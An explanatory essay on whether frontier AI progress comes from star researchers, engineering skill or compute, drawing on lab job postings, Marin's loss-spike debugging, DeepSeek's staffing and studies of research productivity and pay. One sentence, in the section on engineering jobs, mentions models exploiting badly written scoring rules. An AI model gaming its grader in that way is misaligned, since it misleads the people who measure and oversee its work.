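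His main evidence is that models keep improving predictably with scale. This was first clear in pre-training, and Amodei says that Anthropic now sees it in reinforcement learning too. For example, each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points to scores on mathematics contests. He also recalls that GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of literary text, performed poorly on other kinds of writing. The ability to generalise came with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a much broader collection of web pages.

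Much of the work on Amodei's list still takes skill. Somebody had to realise that GPT-1's successor needed broader data and then work out how to collect it. Numerical stability can also be hard to maintain, as the K2 Team's repeated restarts showed. If Amodei is right, inventing new methods matters less than many researchers think, but choosing data well and keeping a run stable could still take rare skill.

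Capable people are replaceable only if the know-how belongs to the organisation, so that a capable newcomer could carry on using the lab's code, data and records of old experiments. A ByteDance employee told 36Kr that the company deliberately keeps two teams of similar ability in some core areas, so that if a competitor hired away one whole team, the other could take over. That suggests even specialised teams are replaceable, but only if the company has already paid for the replacement, since ByteDance wouldn't need a spare team if substitutes were easy to find. Wallstreetcn's article also treats the memory of failed experiments as something departing staff take with them.

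Sutton himself seems doubtful about the way labs now use compute. Patel, who had interviewed him the year before, roughly paraphrased him as saying that a system that could learn as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice tasks to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed that models need far more text than people do and called this a puzzle, but guessed that the difference wouldn't matter in the end. If it does matter, the field is missing an important idea, and whoever finds it could do more for progress than several years of larger training runs.

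### Where the views are compatible

Supporters of all three views can cite AlexNet as evidence. This neural network won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012 and set off the current wave of AI. According to Brockman, Alex Krizhevsky had written very fast code for running neural networks on graphics processors. People in his lab felt sorry for him because he was using it on a set of images that nobody cared much about. His colleague Ilya Sutskever saw that they should try it on ImageNet. The result depended on Krizhevsky's engineering, Sutskever's judgement and chips that had recently become powerful enough.

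Brockman also accepts much of the compute view. In the AI Engineer interview he mentioned a 1990s complaint that neural network researchers had no new ideas and only wanted bigger computers. He thinks they were right to want them. His case for engineers depends on this, since people who can make enormous computers work matter most if those computers are what improves AI.

It may help to think of progress as ideas multiplied by engineering multiplied by compute. Doubling any one of them doubles progress, and if any one is zero, there is no progress. In this model, asking what share of progress comes from compute makes no more sense than asking what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

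It does make sense to ask what accounts for a particular difference between models. The compute used to train the largest models has grown enormously since 2012, so it could easily account for most of the difference between 2012's models and today's. But if two labs have similar clusters in the same year and one builds a much better model, the reason must be people or know-how, unless that lab was just lucky. Sutton was writing about seventy years of research, while a recruiter is thinking about the next model, so they can disagree about what matters most and both be right.

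Part of the dispute remains, because the three inputs may not simply multiply. If compute is the bottleneck, brilliant researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips, and hiring another will add very little. If good judgement is the bottleneck, extra chips will mostly run experiments that weren't worth doing. One recruiter told 36Kr that without the right people a company's compute and data go to waste. The views conflict over which input is scarce now and how hard it would be to get more.

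### Questions that separate the views

Five questions divide people who hold these views. The table gives the answer each would probably expect.

| | Star-researcher view | Engineering view | Compute view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far do skills from other fields carry over? | Not far enough to choose directions or lead large runs | Far, for exceptional engineers | Far enough, with a lab's code and records to learn from |
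| How wide is the gap in ability? | Very wide among researchers | Wide, among engineers as well as researchers | Wide or not, it changes the final model little |
| What limits progress? | Good ideas and judgement | Software that makes huge clusters usable | Chips and data |
| Where did past improvements come from? | A few people's inventions | Better systems and many careful fixes | Larger training runs and accumulated know-how |
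| What happens when leading people leave? | The old lab slows down and the new one catches up | The same, and losing top engineers hurts as much | Little, if the lab keeps its chips and know-how |

Evidence on some of these questions is easier to get than to interpret. For example, it is fairly easy to check whether engineers from other fields become useful at AI labs, and many clearly do. But this is weak evidence for or against the star-researcher view, because an engineer can be useful within weeks and still never be able to choose a research direction.

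The gap in ability between researchers is also easy to misjudge. One researcher may produce ten times as many good results as another because of greater talent, or because the lab provided ten times as many chips. Past improvements show more directly what drives progress, but routine fixes, unlike inventions, usually aren't credited to anyone, so a history based on famous papers will tend to favor the star-researcher view.

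Even departures, which change a lab's staff but not its chips, are ambiguous evidence of how much top researchers matter. A lab that does fine after losing a famous researcher may have had several others who were just as good. If the researcher's new employer then catches up, the reason could be the researcher's talent or knowledge of the old lab's methods, which a less gifted colleague could have brought just as well.

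## How far software engineering skills carry over

Much of the daily work of training a large model would be familiar to an engineer who has kept a search engine or a payment system running. Some of the work also requires knowledge of machine learning, and a smaller part requires judgement about what to try next. How well an engineer from outside the field does depends on how much of each the job involves and how quickly they can learn the skills they lack.

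### Three jobs, sorted by skill

Anthropic's pretraining scaling job is to keep the company's production training runs going. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* does similar work for reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Codex* improves how the company's agents write code, use tools and operate computers. The table sorts each job's main requirements by the skill they mostly depend on.

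| | Pretraining scaling (Anthropic) | RL infrastructure (OpenAI) | Codex research (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General software skill | Fix hardware and network faults, speed up training, build monitoring dashboards, answer emergency calls | Debug distributed systems, cut delays and costs, turn recurring faults into better tools | Make large runs faster and more reliable, work with product teams |
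| ML-specific knowledge | Diagnose odd behaviour during training, add new architectures | Fix numerical problems, trace failures through training data and RL systems | Build graders, reward signals and data mixes |
| Research judgement | Design experiments that improve the model or its training | Turn unexplained failures into hypotheses | Turn a vague problem into an experiment, help decide what goes into a major run |

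General software skill and teamwork cover five of the eight duties that Anthropic lists, seven of the nine for OpenAI's infrastructure job and three of the nine for its Codex job. Someone else might sort a few of these duties differently. For example, an experiment to shorten each training step takes performance engineering as well as judgement. The counts also don't measure difficulty, and the one line about odd behaviour during training may describe the hardest part of the job.

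The entry requirements follow roughly the same pattern. For the pretraining job, Anthropic accepts deep expertise in large distributed systems instead of experience with training language models. OpenAI wants a "strong generalist" for its infrastructure job, but one who has worked on some layer of ML infrastructure. The team decides which changes go into the final training run, but OpenAI doesn't list that among the engineer's duties. A team can apparently use several people with ordinary engineering skills for each person who makes the research decisions.

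Some engineering jobs require machine learning experience. Anthropic, for example, asks for strong experience in the field from the engineer who designs environments where models practise office work. The job includes writing scoring rules that a model can't satisfy without doing the task properly, which is hard for someone who has never seen a model exploit a bad rule. Judging by these few advertisements, newcomers to the field can more easily get jobs working on the computers than on the model's behaviour.

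Machine learning systems needed a lot of ordinary software long before chatbots. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google observed that only a small fraction of the code in a working system does any machine learning. The rest collects and checks data, manages computers, delivers results to users and watches for faults. But they warned that the parts of such a system are entangled, so changing one input can alter the effect of all the others. Software engineers normally limit such effects by dividing a program into parts they can test separately, but this works less well when the parts interact through a trained model.

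### Why ordinary habits can mislead

A bug in ordinary software often stops the program or produces an obviously wrong result, but a training program with a bug may run for weeks and produce a model that is only somewhat worse than it should be. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts such silent bugs into nine categories. Eight of them have no general test for whether an output is correct, so a developer has to work out what a correct output would look like in each case.

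Hugging Face restarted a training run after one trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens because of a bug of this kind. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (jianyuh, 2025) explains that the chips sharing the work of each layer had all started from the same random seed, when each needed its own. The only symptom was that the model performed worse than the team expected. Any programmer could have made the fix, which was to add each chip's number to its seed. Suspecting a bug was harder, because the team had to know how good the model should have been by then.

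Specialists miss these bugs too. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for finding them, reproduced 11 from the records of two widely used Nvidia training libraries. The tool found three more in the latest stable versions, and Nvidia confirmed all three. In some of the bugs, an operation received outdated or wrongly scaled data.

Developers track down silent bugs in AI systems mostly with the same methods they use for other software. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 resolved bugs that had made language models less accurate when serving users. In more than 60% of cases, developers switched settings on and off or wrote the smallest program that reproduced the fault. In about half, they compared the results with those of another system. But about half of the errors came from the code for the model itself or from the low-level code that runs it on the chips. To find those, developers had to look at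 the numbers inside the model and know roughly what they should be, so experience with other software was not always enough to locate the bug.

Noisy results are another difficulty. In one experiment in *K2-Horizon*, the team raised the number of specialised subnetworks in a small model from 4 to 128 and looked for the best learning rate each time. The best rate varied between about 0.003 and 0.01 with no clear trend. The team took this as support for keeping the same starting rate as the number of subnetworks grew. That was sensible, but the evidence was much less clear-cut than a software test that passes or fails. Hugging Face calls machine learning an experimental science and advises teams never to change anything without first testing that it helps.

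*Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025) surveyed engineers, who had the most trouble with basic concepts such as a model's uncertainty and data unlike anything it was trained on. Ten of them said one of their main problems was that existing testing and debugging tools don't apply. Brockman thinks attitude matters most. In his experience, the engineers who succeed are happy to be wrong, and they wait to push a solution that others resist until they know the field well enough to be sure it fits.

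### Finding the cause of a loss spike

A loss spike is a sudden jump in a model's prediction error, or loss, like those in the K2 run. In 2025 Marin, a project that develops models in the open, had loss spikes while training a 32-billion-parameter model, and published an unusually frank account of its attempts to fix them.

The computational side of the run went well. The team began on four groups of Google chips that other users could reclaim at any time, dropped to three when spare capacity ran short, and then moved to an older type of chip. Each time, they had to change how the software divided the work. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), recovery from interruptions was nearly automatic. Google has a reason to praise its own chips, but Marin's account doesn't mention any serious trouble with them either. A good distributed systems engineer could have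 handled this part without knowing much about language models.

When the loss began to spike, the team first had to decide whether it mattered. This took research judgement, and outside experts disagreed. Some said the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable because the loss recovered quickly. The model was also well ahead of the team's smaller models for the same amount of computing, so the team carried on.

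The team also added more monitoring, which is ordinary software work, but interpreting the measurements took skills beyond that. Spikes usually followed an unusually large gradient, the calculation of how each parameter should change after a batch. The gradient's size was typically about 0.2, but the software allowed anything up to 1.0. At step 56,400 the team lowered the limit to 0.2, and the spikes continued. It then limited the changes made to the parameters, and later skipped the most extreme ones. That may have made the spikes less severe but didn't stop them. The team also accidentally left one of these limits off for a few thousand steps, a configuration mistake that may have made things worse.

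A large gradient may not give much warning of a spike. The K2 Team analysed all 376 spikes in its largest run and found that the gradient was a clear signal only in the last ten steps beforehand. A rise of one standard deviation in those steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but an earlier rise did not help predict one. The late rise may simply be the start of the spike. Seeing this takes some statistics, because on a chart a large gradient just before a spike looks like its cause.

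At about step 80,000, Marin's loss jumped and didn't return to its old level. The jump was tiny, as the team wrote in an earlier account, and someone who hadn't learned to read loss curves could easily have ignored it. The team tested explanations one at a time. It rebuilt the stored state of the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes, and training was stable for a few thousand steps before the loss spiked again. Then it tried a different optimizer, which also failed after a promising start. The team concluded that the fault was in the model's attention layers, which relate each word to the others.

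The team eliminated the spikes with QK-Norm, an extra step that keeps the numbers inside those layers from growing too large. They added it to the partly trained model instead of starting again. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion of the run's 6.4 trillion tokens.

Other teams had already reported that QK-Norm prevented spikes. Marin had considered it at the start but left it out because smaller models, and a trial run of a larger one, had trained smoothly without it. The team later said it had been "too proud, too foolish to try." Fixing the run required someone to decide that more patches were pointless, but it didn't require a new idea or rare knowledge. An experienced engineer from another field might have made that decision earlier than Marin's researchers did, or later, and a single case can't show which.

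Other teams have traced similar spikes to different causes. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports the same behaviour in a chemistry model on three types of chip, which ruled out faulty hardware. The developers couldn't trace it to particular data either, but they stopped it by moving a normalisation step within each layer and changing an optimizer setting. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that a popular remedy, skipping the batch of text that seems to set off a spike, only delays the problem. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) notes that a problem in ordinary debugging usually has one matching solution, which helps explain why novices find machine learning harder to debug.

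Two later faults in the Marin run were closer to ordinary software bugs, but they had strange symptoms. In one, the training loss shifted near step 190,000 and stayed there, while the loss on held-back text didn't move. Someone who can read loss curves would suspect that the data had changed and the model was fine. The program that shuffled the data had been stepping through it at a fixed interval, so similar passages could end up close together. A better shuffling algorithm solved the problem.

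On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model also scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison, because its training data included the test questions. The team had fixed the program that was supposed to remove them, but the cluster still held an old copy of the data. Although seeing the questions in advance should have raised the score, the model had learned them in a different format and did worse on the standard one. Programmers know stale copies well as a source of bugs, but few would look for leaked answers when a score is too low.

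### How newcomers fare

Half of Anthropic's technical staff were new to machine learning, and many of them may also be among the half who have doctorates. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Jones describes an early survey of 24 technical staff at Anthropic. Twelve had doctorates, nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology, and none in machine learning. Computer science graduates were the largest group among the other twelve. A physicist with a doctorate has usually spent years on mathematics and noisy experiments, so someone with no machine learning experience may still have most of the background the work requires.

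Newcomers at Anthropic don't seem to be confined to support work. According to the company's careers page, all its papers have engineers among their authors, often as first author. The company draws only a loose line between engineers and researchers, and it advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, it would be odd to give so much credit to people who only carried out instructions.

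Jones estimated that if someone already knows multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability, the equivalent of a few months' full-time study should be enough that a lack of machine learning knowledge is no longer their main obstacle to getting a job as an ML engineer. He thought the path was longer and harder to predict for people without the mathematics. His estimate is about being hired, and leading a large training run surely takes much longer to learn.

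The labs' own training programmes are about as short. In 2022 OpenAI began a six-month residency for researchers and engineers from outside AI, who work on the company's current projects instead of following a course. It takes about 30 people a year, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025). Nearly all residents who perform well are offered a permanent job, and as of that article everyone who had received an offer had accepted. The overall success rate is unclear because these figures don't include how many residents perform well.

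Anthropic's fellowship has clearer results. Since early 2025, more than 200 people have taken part, each spending four months on a research project with a mentor and about $15,000 worth of computing a month. According to Anthropic, over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time. One of the projects was *TASTE*, the test of whether models share researchers' preferences between proposals. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. For the group starting in January 2027, the main technical requirement is strong Python programming, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program*.

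These results are good evidence that able people can do publishable research within months. They are weaker evidence about research taste, because mentors propose the projects, which fellows then choose from and develop. The figures presumably include fellows who already knew machine learning well. Most of the work so far has been on AI safety, where a small team can often test an existing model without training a large one.

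Brockman's estimate of a 50% success rate is less encouraging than the labs' figures. It is a personal impression, and he didn't define success. But he was recruiting at the time, so he had little reason to exaggerate the failures. He also wrote that many of OpenAI's best engineers had come from other fields, which is consistent with some people adapting very well and others never adapting.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

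DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time, and many commentators gave the credit to young, little-known researchers. If they were right, a lab could reach the frontier without hiring established experts. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, written for the Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) checked the commentators' claim against the publication records of 211 of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers.

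They concluded that DeepSeek's researchers were "not so green after all". The median author had 249 citations, and the 31 people who worked on all five papers had a median of 501. The 265 authors credited on OpenAI's o1 model had a median of 338, which is higher than the median for all the DeepSeek authors. It is lower than the median for the 31, but that comparison sets DeepSeek's most committed researchers against everyone at OpenAI who worked on o1, including people with minor roles.

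The citation counts are also unreliable, so small differences between the groups mean little. DeepSeek's author lists include people who worked on data annotation, business and legal compliance (47 on its V3 paper), and they probably pull the median down. Errors in matching names may push it up. The database lists current posts at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka for some authors, which suggests that it has confused them with other people. In a later update, the Hoover Institution (2026) found that the median had risen to 681, partly because other researchers were now citing DeepSeek's own papers. It also put the core group's earlier median at roughly 700 instead of 501.

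The study is more informative about where people learned the work. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions, and just 49 had ever had an American affiliation. Even if the database has mixed up some authors, most of DeepSeek's staff can't have learned to train large models at OpenAI or Google's American offices. DeepSeek also reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of V3 while training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The K2 Team did so 40 times on a run of about the same length. Settings or luck could explain the difference as much as skill, but DeepSeek's team was clearly competent.

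DeepSeek's example counts against the idea that only veterans of a few American labs can build models like its own. It is much weaker evidence about what programmers in general can do, since most of DeepSeek's technical authors were already researchers of some kind.

### Do the successes show anything about ordinary programmers?

The labs choose their newcomers carefully, so the people who succeed there may be very different from the average programmer. OpenAI, for example, recruits students and recent graduates who have done well in contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (*Research Scientist / Research Engineer*, 2026). They take a one-month course and then join a research team. If a month is enough for them, that may be because they learn exceptionally quickly.

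Even a reliable success rate among recruits wouldn't show how common the ability is, because the rate also depends on how well the interviews screen applicants. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 typical programmers apply to a lab and 5% of them could succeed there. If the interviews pass 80% of the able applicants and 4% of the others, the lab hires 40 people who succeed and 38 who don't. Now suppose that 30% could succeed, but the interviews pass only half of the able applicants and a fifth of the others. The lab then hires 150 who succeed and 140 who don't. About half of the recruits succeed in both cases, as Brockman saw, although the ability is six times as common in the second.

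A low acceptance rate wouldn't show that ability is rare either, because OpenAI's residency has about 30 places a year however many good people apply. To find out how many rejected applicants could have done the work, a lab would have to admit some of them, ideally chosen by lottery from those just below the usual cut-off, and see how they did. No lab appears to have published such a trial.

The objection is much weaker against the narrower claim that good engineers can learn the machine learning they need on the job. Labs that pay several hundred thousand dollars a year don't require machine learning experience for every technical job, though they could. They select hard for programming, mathematics and quick learning, and often teach the rest themselves. This suggests that machine learning knowledge is easier to acquire than those skills, though a shortage of experienced applicants may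 also have led labs to hire people without it.

The size of the pool depends on how common that general ability is. Even if only 5% of American software developers have it, that is more than 50,000 people, several times the technical staff of Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

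## How much better the best researchers are than the median

Tens of thousands of people may have the general ability to work at a frontier lab, but the best few could still matter far more than the rest. The star-researcher view is right only if a lab's best researchers are much better than its median researcher. Nobody has measured this gap well, but the available evidence suggests that the best are perhaps three to six times as productive as the median, while their pay can be more than ten times the median.

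### How unequal scientific output is

In 1926 Alfred Lotka studied 6,891 authors in *Chemical Abstracts* who published between 1907 and 1916. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, he found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

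This rule, known as Lotka's law, makes output very unequal. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the law implies that 61% of authors write only one, and that the 6% who write ten or more get about 45% of all the credits, counting a joint paper once for each author. Later data show a similar concentration. Of more than 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011, fewer than 1% had a paper every year, but that group produced 42% of all papers and 87% of those with more than 1,000 citations.

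William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, offered an explanation after looking at publication records from American national laboratories. He listed eight hurdles a scientist must clear to publish a paper, such as finding a good problem, making progress on it, knowing when to stop and writing it up. Failing at any hurdle means no paper, so the chances of clearing each one multiply. Someone who is twice as good as a colleague at three of the hurdles, and equal at the rest, publishes eight times as much. Someone who is 20% better at all eight publishes about four times as much.

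When many independent factors multiply, the results tend to follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. Most values are fairly low and a few are very high. Lotka's formula is a power law, which has an even longer tail. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of the research by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says the two are notoriously hard to tell apart, though a lognormal usually fits slightly better. The choice between them mainly affects estimates of the extremes, such as how good the best of a million researchers would be.

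Shockley's reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a project has twenty steps, all of which must go right. A researcher who gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in 82% of such projects, and one who gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in 36%. But colleagues in a lab can check each step, so the gap should be smaller between researchers on a good team than between researchers working alone.

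Paper counts are a poor measure of ability, though. A laboratory technician can appear on hundreds of papers without coming up with the ideas behind any of them, and some scientists split one result into several papers. A scientist with more assistants and better equipment will also publish more. Lotka's median author is an even bigger problem for the comparison with AI labs, because that author wrote only one paper, and many such people presumably left research soon afterwards. The median researcher at a frontier lab does research full-time and was hired through a very competitive selection process.

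### Ability, luck and resources

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate ability from luck. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published regularly for at least 20 years, so it resembles the staff of a lab more than Lotka's sample does. They measured a paper's impact by how many citations it had ten years after publication.

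They first found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his very first paper, while John Fenn published his prize-winning chemistry late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. One possible explanation is that every paper is a lottery ticket, and the only way to do better is to buy more tickets. But that model didn't fit the data, because some physicists' papers consistently got more citations than those of others who had written just as many. The researchers therefore added an ability factor, Q:

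citations of a paper = Q × p

Here p is the luck of each paper, drawn from the same distribution for everyone, and Q stays constant throughout a scientist's career. On a logarithmic scale, the variance (a measure of spread) was 0.93 for luck, 0.21 for Q and 0.33 for the number of papers in a career. Luck therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the variation for a single paper, but most of it averages out over a career of thirty papers.

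In *How much does performance differ between people?*, the longer review behind the 80,000 Hours summary, Daniel and Todd calculated what these estimates imply for the people at the top. The table compares the top 1% and the top 0.1% with the median, and gives the top 1%'s share of the total.

| | Best 1 in 100, relative to median | Best 1 in 1,000, relative to median | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
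| Luck of a single paper | 9.4 times | 20 times | 8.7% |
| Citations over a career | 7.5 times | 14 times | 7.2% |
| Papers over a career | 3.8 times | 5.9 times | 4.0% |
| Ability factor Q | 2.9 times | 4.1 times | 3.1% |
| Output in jobs such as cook | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 1.9% |

Daniel and Todd put the cooks' share at 3.7%, but a bell curve that matches their other numbers for cooks gives half that, so the table shows the lower value.

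The best physicist in a thousand gets 14 times as many citations as the median one but has only about four times the Q. Judging ability by total citations would therefore overstate the gap more than threefold. Daniel and Todd conclude that differences in Q are the main reason some scientists have so many more citations than others. The estimates don't quite support this, because total citations depend on the product of Q and the number of papers, and the number of papers varies more.

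Q may also include things other than ability. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much it depends on a scientist's education, institution or field. They did show that it is stable. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the difference in Q between the first and second halves of their careers was within the range of chance. A single lucky break is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a lasting advantage, such as thirty years in a well-funded department, could still contribute.

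*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that a model with no differences in talent could reproduce what Sinatra and colleagues found. It upgrades an older model, which can't reproduce those findings. In the older model, scientists writing a paper pick a few earlier papers at random, cite them and copy some of their references, so papers that already have many citations get more, whatever their quality. Physicists probably do differ in talent, but citation counts alone can't prove it.

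Evidence from before a career begins is more convincing. Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) found that each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils scored out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications later in life and 4.5% more citations. If the percentages compound, ten extra points mean about 55% more citations. Contestants have no laboratory or research budget, so those advantages can't explain their scores. But a high score may get them into a better university, which could explain some of the later difference.

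### Tests and surveys of AI researchers

In 2024, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench, a benchmark that compares AI agents with human experts on seven machine learning engineering tasks. The 61 experts made 71 attempts, with eight hours for each. They made no improvement on the starting code in 18% of attempts, and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

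The scores vary widely for people who all knew the field, but it is hard to infer from them how much the experts differ in ability. A ratio can't show how much better one expert is than another who scored 0. The 61 experts made only 71 attempts, so most tried a single task, and the results can't distinguish a better engineer from one who had a good day or got a familiar problem.

The tasks were also small and self-contained. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) contrasts them with real projects, which can have millions of lines of code, vague goals and many people to coordinate. Because METR had already chosen the problems, RE-Bench could measure only a small part of research taste, which supposedly sets the best researchers apart.

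For programmers in general, people make bolder claims on weaker evidence. Daniel and Todd cite the very common claim that the best programmers produce ten times as much as the average one, and a Google executive's claim that they are 300 times as valuable. They think tenfold differences in output do exist. If so, the gap between engineers may be as wide as the gap between researchers, as the engineering view implies.

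The only figures for research taste at frontier labs come from asking people. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, surveyed eight friends who were current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. Better selection of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, which leaves about 1.9 for everything else if the two factors multiply.

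Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of 4 before they saw the answers. Eight friends are a very small sample, and they were guessing about two companies that have never existed. The friends were also estimating the speed of a whole company, which depends partly on how many chips it has. A researcher could be ten times as good as the median at thinking of experiments and still not make the company ten times as fast.

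The AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group that Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to, later built a more detailed model. One of its inputs is an estimate that the best 1 in 1,000 researchers get about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment they select as the median researcher does. The estimate rests partly on a survey of 12 people. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, says that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

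The model assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies it by the same factor. The best 1 in 1,000 are about three standard deviations above the median. If k is the factor for each one, then

k³ = 3.7, so k ≈ 1.55

A researcher who is better than about 84% of colleagues (one standard deviation above the median) therefore has 1.55 times the median researcher's taste. A researcher who is better than about 98% (two standard deviations above) has 2.4 times as much as the median.

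The same assumption gives the share of the total that comes from the top 1%, who start 2.33 standard deviations above the median:

share = Φ(ln k − 2.33) = Φ(0.44 − 2.33) ≈ 0.03

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The top 1% supply about 3% of the total. In a lab with 1,000 researchers, replacing the ten best with median researchers would reduce the lab's taste by about 2%.

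The survey of 12 also provides a rough check on the lognormal shape. Under a lognormal distribution, the factor per standard deviation would be the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The ratio of the two factors implied by the answers was 1.01 assuming a group of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 assuming 100. With so few respondents, this shows only that the lognormal assumption isn't obviously wrong.

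The estimate of 3.7 for AI researchers is close to the 4.1 that the physicists' citations imply for Q at the same point in the distribution. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two numbers measure different things, and both could be off by a factor of two. None of this evidence suggests that the best researcher at a lab is a hundred times better than the median one.

### When one person chooses for many

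The calculation for the top 1% probably understates how much the best researchers matter. The AI Futures Project's model averages taste over all of a lab's researchers, as if everyone worked alone on experiments they chose themselves. In practice, leaders set the direction for many other people. Critics have pointed this out, and a member of the project has agreed that averaging isn't ideal. A more realistic version would have to include how much computing power each researcher directs, which would make the model much more complicated.

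A researcher with excellent taste could add much more by directing colleagues than by working alone. In the lab of 1,000, everyone's taste adds up to about 1,100 if the median researcher counts as 1, because a few high values pull the average above the median. If a researcher with a taste of 3.7 replaces a median one and works alone, the total rises by about a quarter of 1%. If this person instead chooses the direction for 200 colleagues, and their work becomes as valuable as if they all had a taste of 3.7, the total rises by nearly half. The real effect must be smaller, since the 200 still design their own experiments and interpret the results, but it could easily be dozens of times larger than a quarter of 1%.

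Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier forecast implicitly gave the best people much more weight. They guessed that a company with a normal mix of staff already gets half the benefit of having only the best. That would make it about 2.5 times as fast as a company of median researchers, and a company with only the best would be 2.5 times faster again. With simple averaging, the normal company has only about 10% more taste than the all-median one. The difference can't come mostly from the 2.5 covering all skills and the 10% covering only taste.

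Putting one person in charge of 200 others helps only if the lab picks the right person, since someone with bad taste would waste the time of all 200. Luck makes the right person hard to identify. 80,000 Hours compares past success to a lottery, in which the winners end up far ahead even though every ticket had the same chance. Sinatra and colleagues needed about 20 papers to estimate a physicist's Q to within 10%. Few people have led even five frontier training runs, so a lab that promotes someone after one famous success may be rewarding luck.

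Researchers presumably develop taste by running experiments and seeing the results, and some of what they learn goes out of date as methods change. Part of the gap between the best researchers and the median may therefore come from more practice on large clusters, though today's best researchers would still be just as valuable to their employers.

### What researchers earn

Pay is the most visible sign that companies consider some researchers exceptional. In the study of American AI researchers summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, top 1% earnings in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2019, in 2015 dollars. In universities, they rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

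The best industry researchers' pay probably rose between 2001 and 2019 because their work became more valuable to companies, since the jump in pay coincided with AlexNet's success at image recognition. It is very unlikely that the best researchers of 2019 were three times as able as those of 2001. Earnings also rose by 63% for researchers who moved from a university to a company, compared with similar people who changed jobs within academia. The move itself is unlikely to have made them 63% more able, though the companies may have chosen people whom universities were underpaying for their ability.

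Pay at the top has risen much further since then. Epoch AI roughly estimates that in 2026 a postdoctoral researcher earns around $50,000 a year, a star at a frontier lab earns more than $30 million, and most of the star's colleagues earn about $1 million. The figure for stars is the least reliable of the three because it comes from news reports.

The largest sums are disputed. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta that month, publicly denied receiving one. That August the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could be worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called the description inaccurate. Such offers usually consist mostly of shares that the recruit receives over several years,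 so the reported total can be many times what the recruit earns in the first year.

A pay gap can also be much narrower than the gap in output. In the laboratories Shockley studied, where big differences in salary would have seemed unfair, the best-paid scientists earned at most 50% to 100% more than their peers, although some published many times as much. Pay today could be just as misleading in the other direction, overstating the differences between researchers.

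### How small differences can produce large pay gaps

The economist Sherwin Rosen described the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability produce large differences in pay. It requires that one person's work can reach a large market, and that a larger quantity of slightly worse work is a poor substitute for the best.

Epoch AI illustrates the first condition with American wages. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is only 1.4. Any number of people can watch the same film, but a driver can deliver only one load at a time. The second condition holds for singers, because two concerts by someone else won't make up for missing a favourite singer's concert.

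AI research easily meets the first condition, since hundreds of millions of people use the same few models. Suppose a company has revenue of $20 billion a year, and hiring one researcher instead of the next-best candidate would improve its model enough to raise revenue by 0.5%. That researcher is worth $100 million a year more to the company. At a company with revenue of $200 million a year, the same difference in ability is worth only $1 million.

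The second condition is more debatable. Epoch AI argues for it on the grounds that labs have limited computing power. In its example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they all get the same two insights. The superstar is only 50% better but may earn many times as much, because the lab can't get the extra insight by hiring more of the others.

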